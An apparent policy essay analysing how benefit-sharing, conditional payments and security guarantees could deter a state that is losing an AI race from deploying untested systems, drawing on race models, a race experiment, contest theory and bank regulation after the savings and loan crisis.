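# Reducing a losing state's incentive to gamble through benefit-sharing and reassurance

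## Why a state that is losing a race might gamble

Governments and companies in several countries are trying to build artificial intelligence that could do most of the intellectual work people now do, perhaps better than people can. Many researchers describe this competition as a race, because the first state to have such systems might gain a military or economic advantage that the others could not undo. Developers can spend months checking whether a new system might malfunction, fall into the wrong hands or escape its operators' control before they put it to use, but a state that is behind has a reason to skip those checks. One possible remedy is for the leading state to make defeat easier to bear by promising its rival a share of the technology's benefits, some access to the technology, or safety from attack. Whether such promises would work depends on why a losing state would take the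 risk.

A state that is behind in a race and expects to lose (the laggard) might gamble, which means making a choice that raises both its chance of beating the leader and the chance of a disaster. Suppose the laggard is a year behind and has a system that its engineers want to test for a year. If it runs the tests, the leader gets there first. If it skips them, it catches up and may win, but the untested system may also do terrible harm to both states, for instance by setting off a war that nobody intended.

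Whether a losing state gambles depends largely on how bad it expects defeat to be. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has modelled competing blocs in which AI capability, deployment and reinvestment reinforce one another until the followers can no longer catch up. A government that expects this will believe it cannot recover from coming second. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a more extreme model, in which nations prefer a slim chance of survival as first mover to certain doom as follower.

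### Gambling for resurrection

Economists know this behaviour from banking. A bank that owes its depositors 100 million dollars but whose loans are now worth only 96 million is insolvent, and if it closed today its owners would get nothing. Its managers could instead keep it open and put the money into a risky venture that will leave the bank with either 116 million or 66 million, at even odds. The average result is 91 million, a loss of 5 million. The owners should still want the venture, because they keep 16 million if it succeeds, and if it fails the further loss falls on the depositors or on the public fund that insures them. Someone who takes a bad bet because they are close to ruin and would hardly feel further losses is gambling for resurrection. Fear of such gambling shaped American banking law after the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s.

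| Outcome (millions of dollars) | Left in the bank | Loss to depositors and insurer | Left for the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank stays cautious | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| The gamble succeeds | 116 | 0 | 16 |
| The gamble fails | 66 | 34 | 0 |

The last column shows a convex payoff, in which whoever takes a risk gets all of the gains but bears losses only up to some point, so risk itself becomes attractive. It is called convex because the payoff curve is flat on the left, where the owners have already lost everything, and bends upward on the right.

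Losses are less clearly capped for a losing state than for a bank's owners. The law stops the owners from losing more than they put in, but a disaster with advanced AI could kill the state's own citizens, which is surely worse than coming second. The state's payoff is convex only if its government believes that the drop from defeat to disaster is small compared with the gain from defeat to victory. Governments will differ on this.

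### How firm the premise is

Even among banks, gambling is less common than its reputation suggests. Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019), in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, followed American commercial banks through 1985–1994 and 2005–2014. They counted a bank as distressed if it fell in the lowest tenth both for capital and for a score that compares its capital and earnings with the usual swings in those earnings. Over the next year, the distressed banks raised their capital by about 0.80 percentage points of assets in the first period and 0.55 in the second. They also cut dividends, closed branches and slowed their lending, and their measured risk fell. Distressed banks behaved much the same before and after a 1991 law that made regulators step in earlier, which led the researchers to think that forces other than regulation hold managers back, such as fear of a run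 or concern for their own reputations. The next version of the paper, *How Important is Moral Hazard for Distressed Banks?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2020), states the conclusion more carefully, as a finding about what happens on average. There are exceptions, such as the Icelandic banks that refinanced loans to their own owners and other big borrowers after the turmoil of August 2007, in a way that looks a good deal like gambling.

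The study is good evidence that trouble alone does not make banks reckless, but weaker evidence about banks already close to failure. The cut-off for low capital was about 6 percent of assets in the first period and under 8 percent in the second, so a bank could count as distressed while its owners still had something worth protecting. The incentive to gamble is strongest once that stake is gone. If anything, the study gives some hope for reassuring a losing state, because the value of staying in business may have helped keep these banks careful.

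A state's rulers make its decisions, and they have their own stakes in the outcome. In *Risky but Rational*, Goemans and Fey (2008) derive a leader's taste for risk from the wish to stay in office. In their model, a ruler keeps power if more than half of a group of *n* people support her, and each does so with a probability *s(x)* that rises with *x*, the outcome of the conflict. Her chance of staying in office is then roughly Φ[√n (s(x) − ½)], where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This chance follows an S-shaped curve as the outcome improves. At the bottom of the curve, where she is almost certain to lose office, a worse outcome barely lowers her chance and a better one might save her, so she seeks risk even if she is not rash by temperament. At the top, she avoids it.

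Their historical case is Germany in the winter of 1916–17. On their account, the German leadership was so desperate for an acceptable peace that it launched unrestricted submarine warfare, knowing full well that this would probably bring the United States into the war. Britain knew how dangerous the submarines were but would not offer terms that might have ended the war. The case closely resembles a technology race in which a side in difficulty makes a dangerous bet that its opponent could perhaps have prevented with an offer. But it is a single case, and it rests on a judgement about terms that Britain never offered. Under the model, even terms that would make the losing country prosperous may not persuade its rulers if they expect to lose office anyway.

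### Which laggards cut corners

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a working paper marked as preliminary, models the losing state's choice. Two states compete to deploy a risky technology first. Each has a level of technical knowledge from 1 to 3. In every period, each has some chance of moving up a level and then decides whether to wait or deploy. A state that deploys chooses among the versions its knowledge allows. A more capable version is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster. A version one step below what the state could manage is safer, because its engineers understand it better, and at level 3 the danger disappears. Waiting therefore gives a state time to learn how to safely deploy a version that would be dangerous now, but it also gives the rival time to finish first.

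The winner receives 0 and the loser −*e*. If there is a disaster, both receive −1. The parameter *e*, called enmity, is between 0 and 1, so losing is always worse than winning and disaster is always worse than losing. The model is meant to describe rulers who would rather see the other side become a global hegemon than see both countries annihilated.

The laggard's choice depends on its enmity multiplied by the chance that its own weaker technology would work if deployed at once. In this model, a laggard is close to the leader when that chance is decent, and the number of months between the two states matters less. When the product is very small, neither state deploys until it has mastered the technology, and the risk of disaster is zero. In a middle range, the laggard waits, and the danger comes later, if it catches up and both states deploy the safer version. Above a threshold, the laggard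 deploys the most powerful technology it has, and the race is then more dangerous than if the two states were level.

Neither factor is enough alone. Even a bitterly hostile laggard holds back if its system has almost no hope of working, and a state that would not much mind losing is not tempted to gamble on a promising system. Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners near the finish. A runner a little way behind cuts the corner, while those far behind give up and those neck and neck have too much to lose by being caught cheating. Because a close laggard might gamble, the leader may also deploy early, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

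The gamble's risk also affects whether a losing state takes it. In one worked example, with enmity at 0.3, the laggard always deploys when the most powerful version of its system carries less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster, and can hold back when the chance is higher. A modest improvement in safety may therefore lead a state to deploy a system it would otherwise not have used.

The important result for reassurance is that a rise in enmity, when it has any effect, increases the overall risk. Most other quantities in the model can raise or lower the risk, depending on the rest. In the paper's example, Britain would be unlikely to cut corners to beat the United States to a new weapon, but Russia might. Since enmity, *e*, measures how bad it is to lose, a promise that makes losing better should lower it, provided the laggard believes the promise. There is reason for caution in applying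 this result, because the analysis covers only the safest equilibrium available in each situation, which is a best case. It also keeps *e* below 1, which excludes a laggard that would rather see a shared catastrophe than its rival's victory.

Competitors can also be reckless when none of them is behind. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies racing towards artificial general intelligence. They find that above a certain market size, the companies race even though reaching the goal has negative expected value for them. Even fully reassuring a laggard would not reduce that problem.

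### An experiment with an idealised race

Evidence on how people behave when they fall behind in such a race is thin. The most direct comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026). People recruited online played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. From the fifth round onward, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

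Before collecting data, the authors registered a prediction that people would play more safely under a 90 percent maximum than under 60 percent, but the difference was negligible (Cohen's *d* = −0.027, where 0.2 is conventionally small). Players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice among lotteries, did not predict their behaviour. Players in the 10 percent group, added later, chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, compared with about 56 percent in the other two groups.

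The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 people in 172 pairs. In the fullest statistical model, when both players had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead (coefficient −0.296, *p* = 0.048). This result is fragile, because if the model leaves out each player's first-round choice, the estimate shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play. The opponent's last move was a much more consistent predictor. When the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same were about 1.8 times as high (coefficient 0.607, *p* = 0.002). On this evidence, people copy an opponent's Unsafe choice more reliably than they choose Unsafe because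 they are behind, so the title overstates the finding.

The rules of the game also encouraged losing players to gamble. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer the setback. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up in which AI models play the same race, keeps this rule. A player who was going to lose anyway therefore risked nothing by choosing Unsafe, unless the choice put that player level or in front. The instructions thus created a convex payoff, whereas a real disaster would harm the loser too.

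The experiment varied the risk but not the prizes. In every group, the loser received no prize, only the small payments from each round. To test reassurance, an experimenter would have to raise what the loser gets and see whether players who had fallen behind became more careful. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that future work look for ways to protect lagging competitors from the incentive to catch up through risky development.

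### The case for a safer defeat

The online essay *Pause from Behind / Losing Heroically* argues that a state losing a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, should stop racing and show that it has stopped, rather than gamble. It assumes that the laggard cannot catch up at current speeds and that the leader will not slow down enough to be overtaken. It also assumes that the winner takes control of the world, leaving nothing for whoever comes second, and that the laggard would rather survive under a victorious leader than die in a disaster. On those assumptions, the laggard will lose whatever it does and can influence only how dangerous the leader's victory will be. Once the leader sees that the laggard has stopped, it is under less pressure and can spend time on safety. The laggard does not need to be confident that the leader will do so, since any chance of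 it is an improvement.

The argument requires more of the leader than of the laggard. The leader must be able to detect whether the laggard starts again, and must be sure of staying ahead if it does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models AI companies that agree to slow down together, suggests why detection is hard. Progress inside a company becomes visible only after a lag, and the longer the lag, the more a company can gain by breaking the agreement before its rival reacts.

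The essay and the model of Stafford and colleagues mostly concern different laggards, so the essay contradicts the points above less than it seems to. The essay's laggard has no chance of winning, and in the model, too, a state with almost no chance holds back. But a gamble can change a state's speed, and then the essay's first assumption no longer holds. The essay's argument therefore fails for the state in the opening example, which is one year behind with an untested system ready to go and could still win.

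The essay allows two further exceptions. The first is when the laggard hates the leader so much that it would prefer catastrophe, a case that Stafford and colleagues rule out by assumption. The second is when even a second-rate superintelligence would be very useful to its owner, which gives the laggard a reason to keep racing for it. If the leader instead offered the laggard a prize for holding back, that should discourage racing.

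### What could change the choice

An outside party can change the losing state's decision by making losing better, penalizing gambling, or making winning worth less. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* covers the last two. In its model, well-designed liability rules deter unsafe deployment even when the risk is existential, and sharing the prize weakens the incentive to deploy first. Sharing can also make losing better, since what the winner gives up may go to the loser. Like an insolvent bank, a state that believes defeat will ruin it has little left to lose, so the threat of penalties will not deter it much until that changes.

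The leader could reduce the laggard's incentive to gamble by raising the value of losing, which is what the laggard expects to have if it stays cautious and the leader wins. The leader has three main ways to do this. Benefit-sharing would give other states part of the income, resources or services that advanced AI yields. Managed access would supply them with chips, computing power or AI models, while letting the supplier monitor, limit and withdraw that access. Under a security guarantee, the winner would promise not to attack or coerce the losing state, or to defend it if somebody else does.

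## When a better defeat stops the gamble

A laggard must choose between caution and a gamble. If it stays cautious, it wins with a small probability *p*, and otherwise the leader wins. If it gambles, a disaster occurs with probability *d*. If no disaster occurs, the laggard wins with probability *q*, which is higher than *p*.

The choice also depends on what each outcome is worth to the laggard. Let *W* be the worth of winning and *X* the worth of a disaster, which may well be negative. *L* is the value of losing after caution. *F* is what the laggard has if it gambles and loses without causing a disaster. If the leader is so careful that only the laggard's gamble could cause a disaster, the two choices are worth:

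- Caution: *pW* + (1 − *p*)*L*
- Gamble: (1 − *d*)*qW* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *q*)*F* + *dX*

The laggard stays cautious if caution is worth at least as much as the gamble. A leader can influence this choice with promises that change *L* and *F*. A benefit conditional on caution raises *L* and leaves *F* unchanged. An unconditional benefit raises both, because the laggard receives it however it behaved. This makes caution more attractive but also makes a failed gamble less costly.

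### A worked example

Suppose the laggard and the leader each value winning at 100, and defeat and disaster at 0. A cautious laggard wins 5 percent of the time. If it gambles, disaster follows 20 percent of the time. When it avoids disaster, it wins 25 percent of the time, so overall the gambling laggard wins 20 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.25) and loses 60 percent of the time. These numbers are only an illustration, but we can use them to compare the different offers.

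| Laggard's choice | Laggard wins | Leader wins | Disaster | Worth to the laggard | Worth to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | 5% | 95% | 0% | 5 | 95 |
| Gamble | 20% | 60% | 20% | 20 | 60 |

Without an offer, the laggard gambles, because gambling is worth 20 to it and caution is worth 5. To stop the gamble, the leader has to close this gap of 15 with a payment to the loser. The laggard is more likely to receive the payment after caution than after gambling, and the payment must be at least 15 divided by that difference in probability.

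If the leader pays only a cautious loser, the laggard has a 95 percent chance of the money if it is cautious and none if it gambles, so the payment must be 15 ÷ 0.95, or 15.8. If the leader pays any loser, but a disaster would destroy the payment, the chances are 95 percent after caution and 60 percent after gambling. The difference is only 0.35, so the payment rises to 42.9. If the laggard would be paid even after a disaster, the chances are 95 and 80 percent, and the payment rises to 100. Losing is then worth as much as winning, so the laggard has no reason to compete. Such a promise resembles deposit insurance, which pays out whether a bank was prudent or reckless.

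An unconditional benefit therefore discourages the gamble only because a disaster would wipe it out, so its effect depends on how dangerous the laggard believes its own system to be. If the laggard's government puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent rather than 20, the required conditional payment rises only from 15.8 to 18.4, but the unconditional one rises from 42.9 to 63.6. If the government thinks there is no danger, the conditional payment is 21.1 and the unconditional one is 100. This is a serious weakness, since the governments most likely to deploy an untested system are probably those that think it is safe.

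Sharing benefits narrows the gap between winning and losing, but gambling stays attractive unless a laggard that gambles and loses ends up clearly worse off than one that plays safe and loses. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, for example, a player who chose Unsafe and lost ended up slightly richer than one who chose Safe and lost.

The leader could instead punish a laggard that gambled and lost. In the example, a penalty of 25 would have the same effect as a conditional payment of 15.8, because the laggard would suffer the penalty 60 percent of the time. But penalties do little to deter a state that expects ruin anyway, whereas a promised benefit gives it something to lose.

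### How the laggard weighs a disaster

The laggard in the example sees no difference between defeat and disaster, but most governments would. If disaster were worth less than −75, the laggard would not gamble even without an offer, because a 20 percent chance of losing 75 cancels the gamble's advantage of 15. Disaster would then have to be about three-quarters as far below defeat as victory is above it. Many governments would probably rate a disaster that low if it could kill a large part of their population.

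A small offer is enough when the laggard values disaster between 0 and −75. At −50, for example, the gap shrinks from 15 to 5, and the leader needs to promise only 5.3 to a cautious loser, or 14.3 to any loser. Reassurance therefore matters most for a government that sees defeat as almost as bad as catastrophe or thinks catastrophe is unlikely.

### What the leader can afford

The leader keeps 95 on average if the laggard is cautious and 60 if it gambles, so the laggard's caution is worth 35 to the leader. If the leader offers a conditional payment of 15.8, it would pay it 95 percent of the time, so the expected cost is 15, well below 35. Any conditional payment between 15.8 and 36.8 leaves both sides at least as well off as they would be if the laggard gambled.

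The unconditional payment of 42.9 has an expected cost of 40.7, more than the 35 the leader gains. A leader that cares only about its share of the prize would therefore rather let the laggard gamble. It would pay only if it feared the disaster itself, which in this example means valuing a disaster at about −29 or less.

| Offer | Smallest payment that stops the gamble | Laggard expects | Leader expects |
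|---|---|---|---|
| No offer (the laggard gambles) | – | 20 | 60 |
| Payment to a cautious loser only | 15.8 | 20 | 80 |
| Mutual pledge to share the prize | 30 | 32 | 68 |
| Payment to any loser, lost in a disaster | 42.9 | 45.7 | 54.3 |
| Payment to any loser, even after a disaster | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Together, the two sides expect 80 if the laggard gambles and 100 if it does not, so they have 20 to bargain over. The smallest conditional payment that stops the gamble leaves the laggard no better off than it would expect to be if it gambled, and the leader keeps the whole gain. A real leader would be wise to offer more, since it cannot know exactly how the laggard values defeat or rates its own chances.

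### Doubt and detection

The numbers so far hold only if the laggard fully believes the leader's promise. Suppose it sees only a 30 percent chance that the leader will keep it, perhaps because nobody could force a victorious leader to do so. A promise of 15.8 is then worth less than 5 to the laggard, and the leader has to promise 52.6 to get the same effect.

A leader that means to keep its word would lose by offering this, because it would expect to pay 50 to gain 35. For an honest leader, the conditional bargain works only if the laggard puts the chance of payment at 43 percent or more. A leader that plans to cheat can promise any amount, so the laggard has good reason to discount a very generous promise. An unconditional payment would be even worse, because at 30 percent trust it would have to be 142.9, which is more than victory is worth.

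A conditional benefit requires the leader to find out whether the laggard gambled. If a laggard that gambles and loses has an even chance of going undetected and being paid anyway, the payment has to rise from 15.8 to 23.1. The leader may also wrongly accuse a careful laggard. If it could do no better than toss a coin over whom to pay, it would have to offer 85.7, twice the payment needed if it paid every loser. An unconditional benefit may therefore be cheaper when monitoring is poor. The laggard must also believe both that the leader will pay after a careful loss and that it will withhold the money after a gamble.

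### Lessons from contests

Economists who study contests have found a similar problem with rewarding losers. *Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) models contestants who all have the same average performance but can choose how widely their results vary. How much risk they take depends on how far each prize exceeds the last-place prize. Moving money from the best performer to the worst can increase risk-taking because coming last hurts less.

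Suppose three contestants compete for prizes of 100, 30 and 0, and the organiser moves 20 from the top prize to the bottom one, making the prizes 80, 30 and 20. Second place now brings only 10 more than last place, down from 30, while first place still brings 60 more than last. The contest is closer to winner-take-all, and in the model the contestants take more risk. With only two contestants, the same reasoning implies that a transfer from winner to loser does not change risk-taking, as long as winning still pays more. The worked example gives the same result when the laggard sees no danger of disaster.

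Fang and colleagues also ran a laboratory experiment in which participants built their own spread of possible results on a screen. As the model predicts, they chose wider spreads when the prizes were more concentrated at the top. The model supports the point that a better defeat is not enough by itself, but its contestants are equals and none of them can cause a disaster, so it offers little guidance on how large a payment to a laggard should be.

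Gilpatric (2009), in *Risk Taking in Contests and the Role of Carrots and Sticks*, finds that the organiser of an ordinary contest can eliminate wasteful risk-taking by keeping the prize for coming first and adding a penalty for coming last. Applying that rule directly to an AI race would be a mistake. A contestant who is level with the others can usually avoid last place by playing safe, but a laggard that plays safe will probably come last, so a penalty for losing would push it towards the gamble. The penalty has to apply to any state that gambles, whether it wins or loses.

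### Pledging to share the prize

Instead of promising a payment, the leader could agree with the laggard that the winner will give the other side a fixed share of the prize. In the example, a share *s* makes caution worth 5 + 90*s* and the gamble worth 20 + 40*s*. The two are equal when *s* is 0.3, so a mutual pledge needs a 30 percent share.

A mutual pledge requires a smaller share than the 42.9 percent needed for a one-sided payment to any loser, because the pledge also reduces what the laggard would gain by winning. This advantage disappears if the laggard intends to keep the whole prize if it wins. A share of 13.6 percent would be enough if the pledge denied a share to a loser that had gambled but still required the laggard to share the prize after a successful gamble.

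*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) develops an earlier version of this idea for companies. A windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, commits a company to give away much of any extremely large profits it makes from AI. The paper adds this clause to a 2016 race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which each company has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The company with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that the race ends without disaster. For each company, winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, much as in the model of Stafford and colleagues.

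The laggard limits how careful the leader can be. If the leader is ahead in capability by Δ and chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to the laggard, and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity. The laggard is tempted to overtake whenever *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader has to keep its safety at or below that level to win. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster.

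Now suppose the winner must give half of its prize to good causes, and the companies value a dollar spent on those causes 60 percent as much as a dollar they keep. By the paper's formulas, enmity effectively falls from 0.5 to 0.31. The leader can raise its safety level to 0.64 without losing the race, and the chance of disaster falls to 36 percent. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.51, even though it gives half the prize away. If the pledge were 71 percent, there would be no risk of disaster and the leader's payoff would rise to 0.71.

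Bova and colleagues find that companies gain more from joining such a clause when the race is more dangerous, for instance because there are more competitors. They also find that companies would usually prefer the clause to none even after learning who is ahead. To persuade companies to sign, they suggest a clause that takes effect only once every competitor has joined.

In the model, reassuring the laggard also makes the leader more careful, an effect the worked example leaves out. Two features of the model make the policy look better. The benefit is lost in a disaster, which gives everyone a reason for caution, and the companies adjust their safety levels exactly as the formulas require. The money also goes to good causes rather than to the losing company. If the companies care little for those causes, the winner loses more under the clause and the loser is less reassured.

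### When disaster threatens either way

The worked example assumes that a cautious laggard is safe from disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, in its version of May 2026, makes the opposite assumption. Its author, David Tan, considers two equal players who must each decide whether to deploy or let the other side do so. Whoever deploys, the chance of disaster is the same. Call it *h* (the paper writes it as 1 − π). The technology is worth *V* if it works, and the first player to deploy pays a cost *I* and gives a share *S* of the value to the second. A disaster costs each of them *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

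- Deploying first: (1 − *h*)(1 − *S*)*V* − *hD* − *I*
- Letting the other deploy: (1 − *h*)*SV* − *hD*

The expected cost of disaster, *hD*, appears in both lines, so it cancels out. A player therefore prefers to deploy first whenever (1 − *h*)(1 − 2*S*)*V* is greater than *I*, however bad the disaster would be. If there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster that would cost each player 100, and deployment costs 10, a player with no sharing will deploy once the technology is worth more than 12.5. But deployment has a positive expected payoff for that player only if the technology is worth more than 37.5, and for the two players combined only if it is worth more than 62.5. Tan calls the range in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find similar behaviour among companies in a large enough market.

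Tan calculates how large a share of the prize the second player must get before both wait until deployment benefits them jointly:

*S\** = *hD* / (*I* + 2*hD*)

With the numbers above, the share is 40 percent. If each player would lose 1,000 in the disaster instead of 100, it rises to 48.8 percent. The share approaches one half as the disaster gets worse, but never reaches it. The losses from a disaster that threatened whole countries would be far larger than the cost of deploying a system, so modest benefit-sharing would not be enough and the split would have to be almost equal.

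The share has to be so large because the second player gets it regardless of its conduct, and waiting does not make a disaster less likely. The same is true in the worked example if the chance of disaster is 20 percent whether or not the laggard gambles. A cautious laggard then wins 4 percent of the time and loses 76 percent of the time. The unconditional payment needed rises from 42.9 to 100, because a disaster is now just as likely to destroy it after caution as after a gamble. The conditional payment needed rises only from 15.8 to 21.1. So a leader that takes risks of its own makes an unconditional offer useless, but a conditional offer can still work.

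Tan also considers players who think that one side's system is safer than the other's. Deploying first then has an additional value, equal to *D* times the difference obtained by subtracting the player's own chance of causing a disaster from the rival's. If a laggard believes that its own untested system is the more dangerous one, this value is negative, and the prospect of a worse disaster makes it more cautious. If it believes that the leader's system is more dangerous, the value is positive, and the laggard may rush to deploy to save everyone. The leader could therefore discourage a gamble, even before making any payments, by showing convincingly that its own systems are safe.

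Tan argues that inspections and monitoring of computing hardware would calm the early stages of a race, because each side could see that its rival was not yet able to deploy. But near the end, the laggard might learn from them that it was about to lose and deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with a shared prize.

Disaster cancels out of the players' decisions in Tan's model, but not in every model. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* studies two companies that continually choose how fast to advance, and finds that low risk leads to perpetual racing while high risk rules it out. The danger grows with how far the more advanced company goes beyond what is safe, so the companies can reduce it by slowing down together. In Tan's model, a player that holds back gains no safety, because its rival deploys an equally dangerous system in its place.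 Which model fits a real race depends on how careful the leader would be if the laggard held back.

### Sharing the prize among racing companies

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) examines how fast competing companies would develop AI rather than whether they would deploy it. Each company decides how much of its computing power to put into making its systems more capable. Faster research brings success sooner but leaves less time to learn how to make the systems safe. A catastrophe at any company destroys the future value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, one company wins a commercial prize, and companies that succeed earlier are more likely to win it.

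Gan calculates how much safer an extra month of delay must make the industry before a racing company will accept it. He calls this the hurdle, and measures it in cumulative hazard, which is roughly the sum of the monthly chances of catastrophe. There are *N* companies, and each accounts for one *N*th of the industry's danger. By arriving a month earlier, a company gains *r*, the monthly discount rate, because it collects its money sooner. It also gains κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* from better odds of winning the prize. In this expression, κ measures how much a head start matters, and π is the prize's part of the companies' total value. Since the company bears responsibility for only one *N*th of the danger, its gains count *N* times over when it weighs them against the industry's hazard. The hurdle is therefore:

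*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Gan's baseline has three companies, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, κ of 0.075 and π of 0.5. A one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The hurdle is 8.3 percent a month, and the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of that. If a common rule set one speed for all three companies, the hurdle would fall to 0.25 percent a month, because no company could gain on another.

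| Situation | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the most dangerous period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, baseline | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, contest half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Contest does not reward speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all companies | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

When a contest is half as decisive, κ is half as large. Halving π, the prize's share of total value, should have the same effect on the hurdle, since κ and π affect it only through their product. Gan reports a 48.7 percent probability of catastrophe for that case, in line with the 49 percent in the table.

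The claim that benefit-sharing would have this effect is an inference, not one of Gan's results. His π is not the loser's share of the prize. Suppose, though, that the three companies agreed to pool half of the prize and divide the pool equally. The winner would get two-thirds of the prize and each loser one-sixth. The total would be the same, but only half as much would depend on winning, so π would fall by half. If the inference holds, a fairly modest amount of sharing would reduce the danger by about a third. Partial sharing helps in Gan's model because a company that slows down does make a catastrophe less likely. Tan's players, by contrast, need an almost equal split when a disaster would be very damaging.

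Gan describes the calibration as illustrative, so the percentages should not be taken as forecasts. He takes several of his starting figures, including the 75 percent, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody has measured κ, so Gan chooses the value that makes racing companies devote half of their computing power to capability research. The large role of the contest follows partly from that choice. The contest matters less when he tries a starting probability of 25 percent, where removing it closes 69 percent of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule, compared with 91 percent in the baseline.

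### Unequal rivals

The players in Tan's and Gan's models are equal, and Gan's are companies rather than states. Neither model includes a laggard that expects to lose, so neither can be used to determine how large an offer to such a state should be.

In the unreviewed preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two unequal states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and pausing removes the risk but slows a state down. The result depends on the size of the frontrunner's lead, how uncertain the technology is, how bad it would be to lose control of it, and the winner's advantage. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where losing a safe race is as good as winning it, to 1, where the winner takes everything.

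In one situation they describe, called subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway. The laggard then sees a small chance to overtake a rival that has slowed down for safety, and races alone. This is close to the problem reassurance is meant to solve. It also suggests that a leader could make a gamble more tempting if it becomes more careful without offering the laggard anything.

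Roussel and colleagues find that a smaller winner's advantage makes a mutual pause easier to sustain, because states will then pause to avoid a less severe catastrophe. The same is true in the worked example. Without an offer, the laggard holds back only if it values a disaster at −75 or less. If the leader promises 30 to any loser, the laggard holds back at −22.5 or less.

In all these models of AI races, the loser keeps its share however it behaved, so the models cover only unconditional benefits. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* comes closest to a conditional one. It proposes that developers deposit a large sum before they deploy a system, and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. A developer would lose the money for taking the risk, even if no disaster followed. A promised benefit could work the same way for a state with nothing to deposit,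 if the leader could tell whether the state had gambled and would withhold the benefit if it had.

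## What bank regulators do with a bank close to failure

Bank regulators have long dealt with banks that gamble when they have little left to lose. Regulators have far more power over a bank than one state has over another, but they have often failed to stop the gambling in time.

The regulators' difficulty begins with deposit insurance. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) promises to repay each depositor up to 250,000 dollars if a bank fails, from a fund that banks pay into. The promise helps prevent runs, in which customers who hear bad news about a bank all try to withdraw their money at once. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Deposit Insurance for Banks and Credit Unions* argues that deposit insurance has sustained public confidence when banks suffered large losses. But depositors who will get their money back whatever happens have little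 reason to watch what the bank does with it. The bank can then take risks it would otherwise avoid, a problem economists call moral hazard.

### How insurance makes the gamble pay

Suppose a bank has $100 million in safe loans, funded by $98 million in deposits and $2 million in capital, which is the owners' stake. For simplicity, neither the loans nor the deposits earn interest. The bank can keep the loans, which will still be worth $100 million in a year, or replace them with risky projects that are equally likely to be worth $112 million or $84 million, for an average loss of $2 million.

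If nobody insured the deposits and the depositors could see what the bank was doing, the owners would have no reason to gamble. Depositors would get back only 84 million if the projects failed, so to break even on average they would demand 112 million if the projects succeeded. The owners would then get nothing either way, so they would do better to keep their 2 million.

With insurance, the depositors demand nothing extra, because the insurer will make up the missing 14 million if the projects fail. The owners have an even chance of getting 14 million, which is worth 7 million on average, compared with 2 million if they are careful. On average, gambling therefore gains the owners 5 million and loses the insurer 7 million.

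| Owners' capital (millions of dollars) | Owners expect if careful | Owners expect if they gamble | Insurer's expected loss from the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| 16 | 16 | 14 | 0 |

The gamble is the same in every row, but it becomes less attractive as the owners have more of their own money to lose. They prefer to gamble when they have less than 12 million at stake and to be careful when they have more. A regulator can therefore reduce the temptation by making banks hold more capital, but it also has to notice when that capital is running out and act.

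### The savings and loan crisis

In the 1980s, American regulators noticed and did very little. Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and lent the money to home buyers, mostly at fixed interest rates. When rates rose sharply around 1980, the thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. According to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, 415 thrifts with $220 billion in assets were insolvent by the end of 1982. Closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, roughly four times the reserves of the separate government fund that insured them.

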